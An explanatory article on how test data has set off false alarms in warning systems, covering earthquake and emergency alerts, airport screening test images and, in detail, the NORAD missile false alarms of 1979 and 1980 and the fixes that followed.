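# When automated warning systems mistake test data for real events

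## How warning systems work and how test data get into them

An automated warning system monitors for a dangerous event, such as a missile launch, an earthquake, a tsunami or a break-in to a computer network, and raises an alert when its measurements point to one. The organisations that run these systems have to test them, which they do by feeding in invented or replayed data, sending practice messages and holding drills. All of this counts as test input, meaning data that are used to exercise the system and do not describe a current event. Sometimes test input reaches the live system, the one whose outputs people and machines act on, and sets off a real response. The results have ranged from puzzled television viewers to closed airports and nuclear forces on alert.

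### From sensor to action

A warning passes through four stages. A sensor measures something, a processing stage interprets the measurements, a message carries the conclusion, and a person or a machine acts on it. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, runs through all four in seconds. It detects earthquakes that have already begun, rather than predicting them, and sends a message ahead of the shaking if there is time.

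According to USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*, the fastest waves from a rupturing fault, P-waves, travel at about 3.7 miles a second and generally do not shake the ground hard. The more damaging S-waves follow at about 2.5 miles a second. Seismometers near the fault (USGS plans a network of nearly 1,700 stations) detect the P-waves and send their readings to a processing centre, where software combines data from several stations to estimate the earthquake's location, size and shaking. If the estimate passes a threshold, USGS issues a ShakeAlert Message. Licensed partners turn the message into a phone alert to drop, cover and hold on, or into an automatic command that slows a train or closes a valve. In a town 50 miles from the epicentre, the S-waves arrive about 20 seconds after the rupture starts, so the warning time is 20 seconds minus the time needed to detect the earthquake,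 process the data and deliver the alert.

Only the first stage measures the ground directly. Every later stage works on data from an earlier one, so invented readings that enter the stream go through the same stages as real ones.

Missile warning follows that path more slowly. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), investigated the American system after a run of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, divides it into sensors, computer centres with their communication links, and command posts. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less, so duty officers had a few minutes to judge the data. By contrast, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, by Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), points out that neither scientists nor emergency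 managers have time to approve an earthquake alert before it goes out.

### Why live systems need realistic tests

Warning systems rarely have anything to report, so a fault can go unnoticed for years until an emergency exposes it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, did not test the US Emergency Alert System nationwide until 9 November 2011, although broadcasters and cable operators must use it to relay a presidential warning to the public. The agencies sent the real code for a presidential alert with the location code for Washington, D.C., because no code existed for the whole country. FCC officials believed that all relay equipment would treat the Washington code as national, but according to the FCC's *Review of the Emergency Alert System* (2015), some equipment rejected the alert as out of area and cut it off partway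 through. Most stations did receive the alert and pass it on.

In an order published in the Federal Register (2018), the FCC said that state and local tests also make emergency staff more proficient and the public better able to respond. *Tests of EAS procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires most US radio and television stations to send the alert codes at least once a week and a fuller test, with attention signal and script, once a month. These routine tests have their own codes, but stations kept asking the FCC for waivers to drill with the codes for real emergencies. The 2018 order allowed this up to twice a year. The organiser must tell the public beforehand, coordinate with police, fire services and emergency call centres, and state in the message, where technically feasible, that the event is only a test.

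When the FCC chose a code for later national tests, it had to decide how closely a test should copy a real alert. A real presidential alert overrides every other alert and can run for any length of time. The National Periodic Test code that the FCC adopted has ordinary priority and a limit of two minutes. It is clearly marked as a test, so it doesn't need a publicity campaign to explain it. It also leaves the override and the unlimited length untested on air, and the FCC suggested that FEMA might check those in a test bed, away from the public network. The industry estimated that a full imitation would have taken three years and cost at least $3.3 million more. Worse, a test with top priority could have displaced a real local warning while it ran.

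Airport X-ray screening has the same problem on a smaller scale. To keep screeners alert, the machines superimpose pictures of weapons or bombs on the images of passengers' bags. The words "This is a test" normally appear only after a short delay, because screeners who saw them first would have nothing to find. Until the words appear, screeners cannot tell the test from a real threat.

### How a test becomes an alarm

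Five routes lead from a test to a false alarm.

Simulated data can enter live processing. The computers then treat a scripted attack like real sensor readings, and every later stage works correctly but on false data. This happened on 9 November 1979, when test data got into the online computers of the North American missile warning centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

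A test message can share the format of a real one. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) used to check its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the attack format, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater describe how a faulty circuit replaced some of those zeros with 2s in June 1980. A stray digit would have meant very little in a test message that looked nothing like an attack message.

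A test label is any mark (a field, a code, a spoken phrase or a separate channel) that identifies a message to the receiver as a test. It can be lost or misread on the way to the receiver. In the 2011 national test, the label was in the audio but missing from the text. Equipment generated the on-screen text automatically from the live code, so it announced a national emergency in the Washington area while a live announcement from FEMA explained that the event was only a test. Deaf viewers had only the text. The FCC had foreseen this and arranged for a slide reading "Only a Test", but some cable providers could not display it.

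A missing label also led to the evacuation of Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson airport in April 2006. A screener saw a suspicious device on her X-ray screen. It was a test image, but the notice that should have identified it never appeared. Accounts differ slightly on why. The security writer Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, blames software that failed to display the usual message, whereas the head of the Transportation Security Administration said in AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* that the screener pressed a button that should have identified the test and got no response. Staff searched the bags on the belt by hand and found nothing. Since the device might still be somewhere in the airport, officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and the shutdown affected at least 120 flights.

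A person can mistake a test for a real event even when the equipment works. In April 2002, a screener at Los Angeles International Airport saw a test image of a gun in a carry-on bag and raised the alarm. Screeners there knew about test images and were supposed to report them to their supervisors as tests, but this screener took the image for a real weapon, officials told the Los Angeles Times (*LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed*). The airport partly evacuated two terminals and delayed fifteen flights before federal officials worked out that the image was a test.

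Finally, one organisation's test can set off another organisation's detector, and the people watching that detector may not know it is a test. Emergency alert equipment is vulnerable to this because stations pick up alerts from one another's broadcasts and relay them automatically. In its 2018 order, the FCC refused to let public service announcements include live alert codes because they could trigger false alerts in equipment downstream. It instead permitted an imitation, developed by FEMA, that sounds familiar to listeners but does not trigger an actual alert.

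These routes can combine, and the people who respond to the warning may have done nothing wrong. In Atlanta, the label meant to identify the test failed, and the screeners then followed their procedure. The head of their agency apologised for the delays and said he was pleased with the screeners' performance.

### False alarms and missed events

A false alarm is an alert issued when no real event is occurring. A missed event is a real event that triggers no alert, or whose alert someone dismisses. Any system that works from uncertain measurements will produce some of both, and its operators can shift the balance by changing the alert threshold.

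Minson and colleagues quantified this for earthquakes. They imagined a system with perfect information about the size and position of every rupture the moment it begins. Its forecast of the shaking at a given spot would still be uncertain, typically by about a factor of two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes and counted the outcomes for a user who suffers damage when the ground's peak acceleration exceeds 20 per cent of gravity. They counted an alert as false if the shaking at the user's location fell short of that level, even though an earthquake was always under way.

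| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

A perfect system alerting at even odds would miss nearly three-quarters of the damaging earthquakes because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. The forecast exceeded the damage level in only 0.051 per cent of the simulated cases. Only a tiny share of the remaining cases shook so much harder than forecast that they passed the damage level, but there were so many of these cases that they still produced more damaging earthquakes than the large ones did.

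Where to put the threshold depends on what a response costs. Let *r* be the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting, *m* the number of missed alerts for each correct one, and *f* the number of false alerts for each correct one. The share of the preventable loss that the system saves is then:

(1 − (*f* + 1)/*r*) / (*m* + 1)

For someone who only has to get under a desk, *r* is large, false alarms do almost no harm, and a low threshold works best. With *r* at 100, acting on a 50 per cent chance of damage saves 28 per cent of the loss. Acting on a 5 per cent chance saves 80 per cent, although 79 per cent of the alerts are then false. A nuclear power plant is at the other end of the scale because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts are a good tool for such a user.

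Missile warning also used a low threshold in 1979, and people sorted the results. The satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing a launch and swamping the system "a continuing problem". That year the command posts held 78 missile display conferences, the lowest of three levels of conference call, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They held another 1,544 routine ones for everything else. They moved up to the next level, a threat assessment conference that brings in senior officers, only twice.

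Changing the alarm threshold does little to prevent false alarms from test data. A threshold screens out weak or doubtful signals, but test scenarios usually produce strong, clear ones because they are designed to make the system respond. A threshold high enough to screen out a simulated mass attack would also screen out the real attack it imitates.

### Sensor errors are a different fault

Several well-known false alarms did not involve tests. In 1960 a US missile-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. In September 1983 sunlight on high-altitude clouds caused the Soviet satellite warning system to report five incoming American missiles.

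On 4 December 2025, phones received a ShakeAlert warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The preliminary analysis in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the alert to five seismometer stations. Faulty communications produced false readings from three of them, the instrument at a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The processing software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

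Engineers can reduce errors of this kind by improving the instruments, the links and the software that interprets the readings. With test data, there may be no faulty instrument to find. The data can be complete, consistent and typical of a real attack or earthquake because somebody designed them that way, so they are hard to recognise from their content alone. The fault lies in where they came from and how they reached the system.

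## The simulated missile attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the live displays at the North American missile warning centre showed a mass Soviet attack generated by a scenario for testing software. For several minutes, officers in several command posts had to treat it as a possible war, and military aircraft took off. The fullest early account is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a top secret memorandum to President Jimmy Carter from his defence secretary, Harold Brown, with covering notes by the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his military assistant, William Odom.

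### Testing on the live system

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, had its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Computers there processed data from satellites and radars around the world and sent warnings to other command posts. The system, called 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions by GAO's count in 1981.

In November 1979 the 427M system was in use but unfinished. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Air Force conceived it in 1968 but did not bring it on line until 1979. Its formal "initial operational capability", originally due in 1976, had slipped to November 1981, partly because the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military command computers, which were not designed for real-time work. GAO found in 1978 that NORAD was spending nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, on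 getting the standard software to work. NORAD therefore had a lot of new software to test, and it ran tests on the same system it used to watch for missiles.

When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD after the false alarm, he asked why officials had allowed development testing on the 427M computer. His briefers replied that NORAD had earlier recommended an auxiliary computer for isolated testing, but had not got one because of "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive's 2012 history of the episode.

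### From first alarm to all-clear

The software under test on 9 November simulated a Soviet missile attack. The simulation passed into the regular warning display by a route that investigators never established. The system then automatically sent the warning, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The simulated attack appeared on screens at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

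NORAD's operations staff started the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid while the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. NORAD also alerted its interceptor forces, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct US forces in a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, without the president or the defence secretary.

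Brown's memorandum and a short note on the anniversary, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, give enough times for a rough chronology.

| Time from the start | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test attack appears on NORAD's live display and spreads to other command posts | Brown |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice anomalies | Brown |
| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD | Brown |
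| 3 minutes | Test data stop entering the live system | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | The threat assessment conference judges the attack spurious | Brown |
| 8 minutes | NORAD declares its confidence that no attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

The six-minute and eight-minute figures may both be right. Brown counted from the first alarm to the conference's judgement. The foundation counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment, and the National Security Archive also gave eight minutes in a 2020 posting. The judgement and the assessment could be separate decisions made a couple of minutes apart, although Brown did not describe them that way.

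Even six minutes was a long time for nuclear warning. Robert Gates, a former CIA director who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so the officers might have needed all of that time to reach a firm conclusion. But they had good reasons for doubt within the first minute, and the conference ended without anyone calling the third-level missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

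Accounts disagree about whether US nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

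Brown's account is more reliable than the later ones because he wrote it within two weeks of the event, in secret, to a president who could have checked it. But he also wanted to reassure Carter, so his account isn't conclusive. The later writers may have taken a detail from the false alarm of 3 June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

Official accounts were not always reliable either. On 28 November 1979 the State Department told the NATO allies that the interceptors had taken off because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found that there had been no such alert.

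### Why the attack looked real

Brown wrote that the attack was not "immediately identifiable as spurious." The staff could not tell from the screen which data came from a sensor and which from a test.

According to Wright, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers had practised for this kind of attack, which would have made the display more believable.

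The warning also didn't look like a local fault. Wright notes that it appeared at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre. All four were showing the output of NORAD's computers, so their displays together were no better evidence of an attack than one of them, though someone comparing notes by telephone might have taken them as strong confirmation. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault misleads several apparently separate parts of a system at once.

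### What exposed it

The command posts also received information that did not pass through NORAD's computers. Hart and Goldwater describe the arrangement in 1980. The infrared warning satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four major command posts. NORAD analysed the same data and sent its results to the other three. Duty officers at SAC and the Pentagon therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one from NORAD and one directly from the sensors.

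On 9 November, NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites had detected no matching launches and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Brown credited the direct paths from these sensors with letting officers at SAC and the Pentagon find anomalies in under a minute.

The officers also had to know that the sensors were working, because a radar screen can be blank during an attack if the radar or the line from it has failed. Brown told Carter that the satellites, their transmission systems and the radars were all operating normally, so the lack of detections counted as evidence against an attack.

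The satellites and radars are independent sensors, so neither shares the other's faults. US missile warning had long relied on comparing them. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, officers look for two different physical effects of an attack, the heat of the rocket motors and the radar echo of the missiles. In a real attack, the satellites should report first, shortly after launch. Pave Paws should detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars should detect land-based missiles several minutes after that.

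The designers intended this rule for ambiguous sensor data. It also worked against test data, but only because the test data had entered downstream of the sensors. If the test had also sent matching false signals to the direct satellite and radar feeds, the officers would have seen two sources agree.

The protection covered only some of the sensors. All the others, including the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars, reported only to NORAD. The other command posts received those data after NORAD's computers had processed them, so they could not use them to check the computers. The comparison was easy on 9 November because the sensors were detecting no missiles. Sagan has pointed out that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could have made the alarm more dangerous, because the sensors would have had a real missile to detect.

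### The "wrong tape"

The usual explanation of the alarm is that somebody at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake. Newspapers reported this at the time based on Pentagon briefings, and Gates repeated it in his memoirs. Wright writes that a technician inserted the tape, while UPI (2019) reported that an officer loaded a tape of war games.

The National Security Archive calls this version a distortion. The simulated attack came from software that NORAD was using to test the 427M computers, and it was "inexplicably transferred" to the live display. A tape may still have been involved. The State Department told the NATO allies that it blamed the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape and that no operator had made an error. Even if that is right, the tape was the correct one for the test, but its contents mistakenly reached the live system.

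The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Better labels and training should help if a technician picks up the wrong tape. But if the equipment allows test data to reach the live display, staff can load the right tape, follow the procedure and still cause a false alarm.

NORAD had an Operations Review Board, similar to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, investigate the incident. NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, summarised the findings in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff on 14 March 1980. According to Hartinger (1980), the board spent four months on testing and analysis, and delayed its report for a final test on 14 February. It focused on equipment called the Message Generator Recorder, but could not reproduce its "precise mode of failure" on 9 November. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or a combination.

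Other official accounts sounded more certain. A White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated that June attributed the alarm to the "inadvertent injection" of a test scenario, which rules out a deliberate act but doesn't explain the mechanism. In 1981 GAO went further, attributing the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 to errors in operating procedure and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. But GAO was investigating whether the rules for buying computers had caused the failures, and it worked mainly from documents. Hartinger's board had tested the equipment for months, so its uncertainty deserves more weight than GAO's summary.

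Engineers normally check a repair by recreating the conditions that caused the failure and seeing whether it happens again. NORAD's engineers could not reproduce the fault, so they could not show that they had found and fixed it. They could only add safeguards around the equipment or move testing elsewhere.

### How many missiles, and who was told

Reports of the attack's size range from 200 to 2,200 missiles. Brown's figure of more than 200 covers only submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive's 2020 posting gave 1,400 ballistic missiles, which could include land-based ones, so those two figures are compatible. The 2,200 figure comes from a story about a telephone call that probably took place on another night.

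Gates recounted the story Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes, and waited for a second call before waking the president. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles, an all-out attack. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

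Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which places the call in November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. Daryl Kimball's Inter Press Service article also gives that date, but the version he published with the Arms Control Association (Kimball 2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The June alarm fits better. Hart and Goldwater put its start at 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, and Odom said afterwards that he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie". The alarm came from a faulty circuit that replaced zeros with 2s, which could easily produce the figure of 2,200 missiles, though not 250. Neither Odom nor Brzezinski mentioned any call between them in the covering notes to Brown's memorandum, written less than two weeks after the November alarm. This is only weak evidence for June, because the notes are short.

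The two alarms may have been conflated in memory, and a third could have added to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to report a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

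The date of Brzezinski's call affects how we judge the government's account in November. Sources told the New York Times that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. In 2012 the National Security Archive believed that Brzezinski had received the call that night, so it took this statement as an attempt to hide the call. If the call came seven months later, the newspaper's sources may have been telling the truth.

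The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, believed the reports and found them alarming. Within days of the incident, Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed Carter a message in which Brezhnev complained that nobody had told the president or the defence secretary. Brezhnev wrote that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without their knowledge, and that such errors had to be ruled out completely. When Senator Hart raised the same point at NORAD, the briefers told him that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

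Carter's advisers disagreed about Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. The hard-liners won, and on 4 December the State Department told the Soviet embassy that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow replied that its concern had been "profound and natural".

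### Separating the test system

Brown told Carter that NORAD no longer allowed anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. He wrote that this had "eliminated" the possibility of another such incident. The Pentagon was also reviewing its procedures for launching interceptors and command aircraft.

Brown's word "eliminated" was too strong, because the new rule still allowed the connection and depended on people remembering to give notice and on the notice reaching every command post. He was also writing in November, nearly three months before the review board finished its tests, and could not have known how the scenario had reached the live display. Advance notice would certainly have helped the officers on duty by giving them an innocent explanation for what looked like a sudden mass attack. But officers who expect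 test data may be slower to believe a real warning.

For better protection, NORAD built an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs with no physical or electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. It did the same work as the live 427M system, using computers leased from Honeywell and some equipment bought from Ford Aerospace. Programmers could develop software there and test it under heavy loads without risk to the live displays. GAO put the cost at $16 million and concluded that this type of false alarm should not recur, since NORAD no longer tested software on the live system.

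This was largely what NORAD had asked for before the alarm. The sum looks small beside the total cost of 427M, which had overrun its budget by $80 million to $100 million. According to Hart and Goldwater, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months were completed in less than two after 9 November. Even so, the facility did not begin working until 29 September 1980, almost eleven months after the alarm, and NORAD did not expect it to be fully operational until March 1981. In the meantime, NORAD relied heavily on the ban on unannounced connections to prevent a similar false alarm.

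After software development moved off site, other tests still ran on the live network, because NORAD could not check all of its radars, satellite ground stations and communication links on a copy in Colorado Springs. On 6 March 1980, less than four months after Brown's assurance to Carter, an operator at a ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly during a test, so test data went to NORAD as real data, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

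## The missile-warning test failures of March and June 1980

The leak of test data from Australia was NORAD's second in two days. The first came on 5 March 1980, when engineers were running simulation tapes through Pave Paws West, a new radar in California that had not yet entered service. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two tapes ran without trouble. A third started at 19:44 GMT. The radar's computer classified one of its simulated targets as real and sent it to NORAD. A minute later, NORAD convened a missile display conference.

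The test on 6 March was larger. It was due to last six hours and linked an early warning satellite and its ground stations to NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. At 19:00 GMT, staff at a data centre told the ground station in Australia to throw a switch. The switch ended up in the wrong position, so test data was transmitted as real data, and NORAD convened another missile display conference at 19:04.

One switch determined whether the data counted as real, and two memoranda of 7 March differ on who was responsible for its wrong setting. The Joint Chiefs' draft blamed the operator in Australia. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that an operator at Buckley, a satellite station in Colorado, had ordered the Australian station to use the wrong setting. Perry's version may be more reliable, since the chairman's own staff advised him to shelve the Joint Chiefs' draft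 as "poorly written".

### Why no forces reacted in March

Neither leak led to a conference above the lowest level, and no bomber crews or fighters moved. On 5 March a NORAD general was watching the test, and everyone knew the radar was not yet operational, so nothing it reported could count as a valid warning.

The precautions on 6 March were more elaborate. A general again supervised, and every participant and every command post that would receive the data had a briefing and 72 hours' notice. Warning lights in NORAD's command centre showed that a test was in progress, and an open voice line connected all the users, so everyone concerned learned of the error at once.

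These precautions gave people information about where the data came from and how it reached them, and did not depend on the data's content. This information mattered more than it had in November 1979, when the simulated attack entered NORAD's computers and the direct feed from the satellites exposed it. On 6 March the test data entered at a satellite ground station, before reaching NORAD. The satellites fed all four command posts directly, so the direct displays could well have shown the same false launches as NORAD's, leaving only the radars as an independent check.

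Perry told the defence secretary that the test procedures ruled out a false alert. He must have used "alert" to mean a reaction by the armed forces, because false data had just got through twice. The contractor was to change the radar's software, and NORAD was to correct the procedure for the switch. Both remedies dealt with planned and announced tests.

### A line check in the format of an attack

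The June alarms came from NORAD's test of its lines to the other command posts. The test ran continuously, so nobody could give 72 hours' notice of it. The test messages had the format of an attack warning and carried no test label. They differed from a real warning only in showing zeros for the number of missiles.

A minicomputer at NORAD, which Hart and Goldwater call a communications multiplexer, took results from the main warning computers and assembled the messages for transmission. One of its integrated circuits began turning some of the zeros into 2s. In binary, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit (0000 and 0010), so a very small fault can change one into the other.

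The table below uses a simplified message with two four-digit fields to show how this produced the displays at SAC on 3 June.

| Message | Submarine-launched missiles | Land-based missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Normal line check | 0000 | 0000 |
| First false display | 0002 | 0000 |
| 18 seconds later | 0200 | 0000 |
| 6 minutes after the first | 0000 | 2020 |

The circuit inserted the 2s into randomly chosen fields of messages to randomly chosen command posts. NORAD's own staff did not see them because, as Harold Brown explained to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), information reached NORAD's screens by a different route that bypassed the minicomputer. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could truthfully report that their screens showed no attack while their equipment was sending warnings of one to other command posts.

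On 28 May, a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time 9,000 appeared at the alternate command centre in Maryland. The numbers vanished too quickly for anyone to act on them. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later.

### The alarm of 3 June

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first warning, SAC's duty controller had ordered all alert crews to go to their bombers and tanker aircraft and start the engines.

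The controller was following the rules, because SAC took this step even when it knew that the data were ambiguous. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defence secretary traced the practice to the end of the airborne alert, under which armed bombers flew continuously in the 1950s and 1960s. Now that the bombers waited on the ground, SAC had to ready them on any indication of an attack, however unlikely. It set a very low threshold because starting an engine takes little effort and is easy to reverse, whereas a bomber still on the runway when a missile lands is lost.

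The display soon cleared. SAC's commander told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski circulated, the president's airborne command post had by then taxied into position for take-off at Andrews Air Force Base, where a senior officer held it. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, adds that missile launch officers were told to stand by for orders, a detail not in the fact sheet.

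Six minutes after the first display, the numbers came back, and SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly detected by the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. SAC had no direct line from those radars, but its direct line from the satellites had shown no launches. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles appeared, all apparently already landed.

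According to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), NORAD judged the information false about a minute after the conference began. Ten minutes later, the Pentagon officer nevertheless raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. It was an odd way to do so, because a threat assessment conference triggers its own precautions. The National Security Archive notes that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in response and stayed up for several hours, although the officers had already established that the warning was false. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down a minute later.

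### Three clues

The officers had recognised the error long before that. Hart and Goldwater's interviews with Air Force staff indicate that every command post reached this conclusion within minutes, and Brown gave Carter a figure of two to three minutes. They had three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack. They jumped from 2 to 200, disappeared and returned as a different kind of missile.
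- The command posts were receiving different numbers. At first only SAC had any, and the alternate command centre had none throughout.

Only the first of these clues was plainly available in November 1979, when NORAD's computers sent one coherent scenario to all the command posts. The June 1980 data were easier to reject because a broken circuit had produced them at random. A good test scenario lacks the other two clues because its writer makes the sequence plausible and the displays consistent.

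The clues were also less decisive in practice than on paper. Officers who were sure of the error still spent about half an hour on it. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and worried about what would have happened if a real attack had followed. An enemy might introduce stray data on purpose to keep the command posts busy searching for a fault. The senators asked, but did not answer, whether any checklist could cover such a case and whether controllers had enough training to know when to set it aside.

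### The repeat on 6 June

Carter had asked what triggered the display. The day after the incident, Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the Pentagon did not yet know. He added that this incident and the earlier ones had "sufficiently disturbed Defense" for Perry to lead an expert panel reviewing the whole system.

NORAD meanwhile installed a software trap, a program change meant to recognise the error if it recurred and block the false message. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce and trace the fault. This was a reasonable way to find an intermittent fault, but NORAD did it on the live system, with the other command posts still connected.

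The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not catch it in time. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

This time the officers on the conference call dealt with the alarm faster. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the missile display conference ended after about two minutes. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that the alarm was not escalated to a threat assessment conference and that the president's command aircraft did not move. GAO later listed 6 June among the threat assessment conferences, which seems to be a mistake, since Hart and Goldwater also leave it out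 of their list.

The open telephone line probably helped. After 3 June the command centres had set up a permanent secure connection, known as Voice Tell, so that one centre could immediately tell the others to disregard a false display. But SAC had not yet changed its rule about bomber crews, and they still ran to their planes, although everyone had known for three days that the system might produce this error. The false numbers continued for about 14 minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first of them, long after the conference had ended.

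NORAD then switched to its Mission Essential Backup Unit, which had completely different hardware and software and did not use the suspect minicomputer. All the command centres would now receive the same information, but NORAD gave up some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail.

### How sure was the diagnosis?

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. They had better evidence than the board that investigated the November alarm, because the error had recurred in the same computer configuration. Budura notes that in all three events, large numbers appeared suddenly and differed from one command post to another.

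Nobody fully explained how the chip had failed. Engineers found tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses, including one by Texas Instruments, ruled that out as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. A circuit that only changed 0 to 2 could explain displayed counts of 200 or 2,020 missiles, but not in any obvious way the 9,000 shown on 28 May or the 6 shown on 6 June. The display equipment may have added several fields together, which would give 6 from three 2s, but this is a guess.

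The diagnosis is still the most likely explanation, but it has gaps. They are a good reason to judge the repairs by whether they would keep any corrupted message from spreading, whatever corrupted it.

### What NORAD changed

NORAD first replaced the line check with a message in its own format, which reported only the state of the communications system. The new message had no space for a number of missiles, so a stray digit could no longer turn it into an attack warning. If the equipment sent a message containing missile numbers, an alarm would sound in NORAD's command post. The change removed a hazard in the original design that had existed regardless of the chip failure.

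NORAD next added software that followed each message through its preparation and checked that the outgoing version matched the incoming data. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard technique in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect changes made in transit. Both checks would catch a circuit that altered digits, but neither would have caught the simulated attack of November 1979, because the false data had entered earlier and the output would have matched the input.

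NORAD also gave its staff a display of the messages they were sending to the other command posts. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. Someone at NORAD could then spot a false message, but genuine warnings also had to wait for the commander's release.

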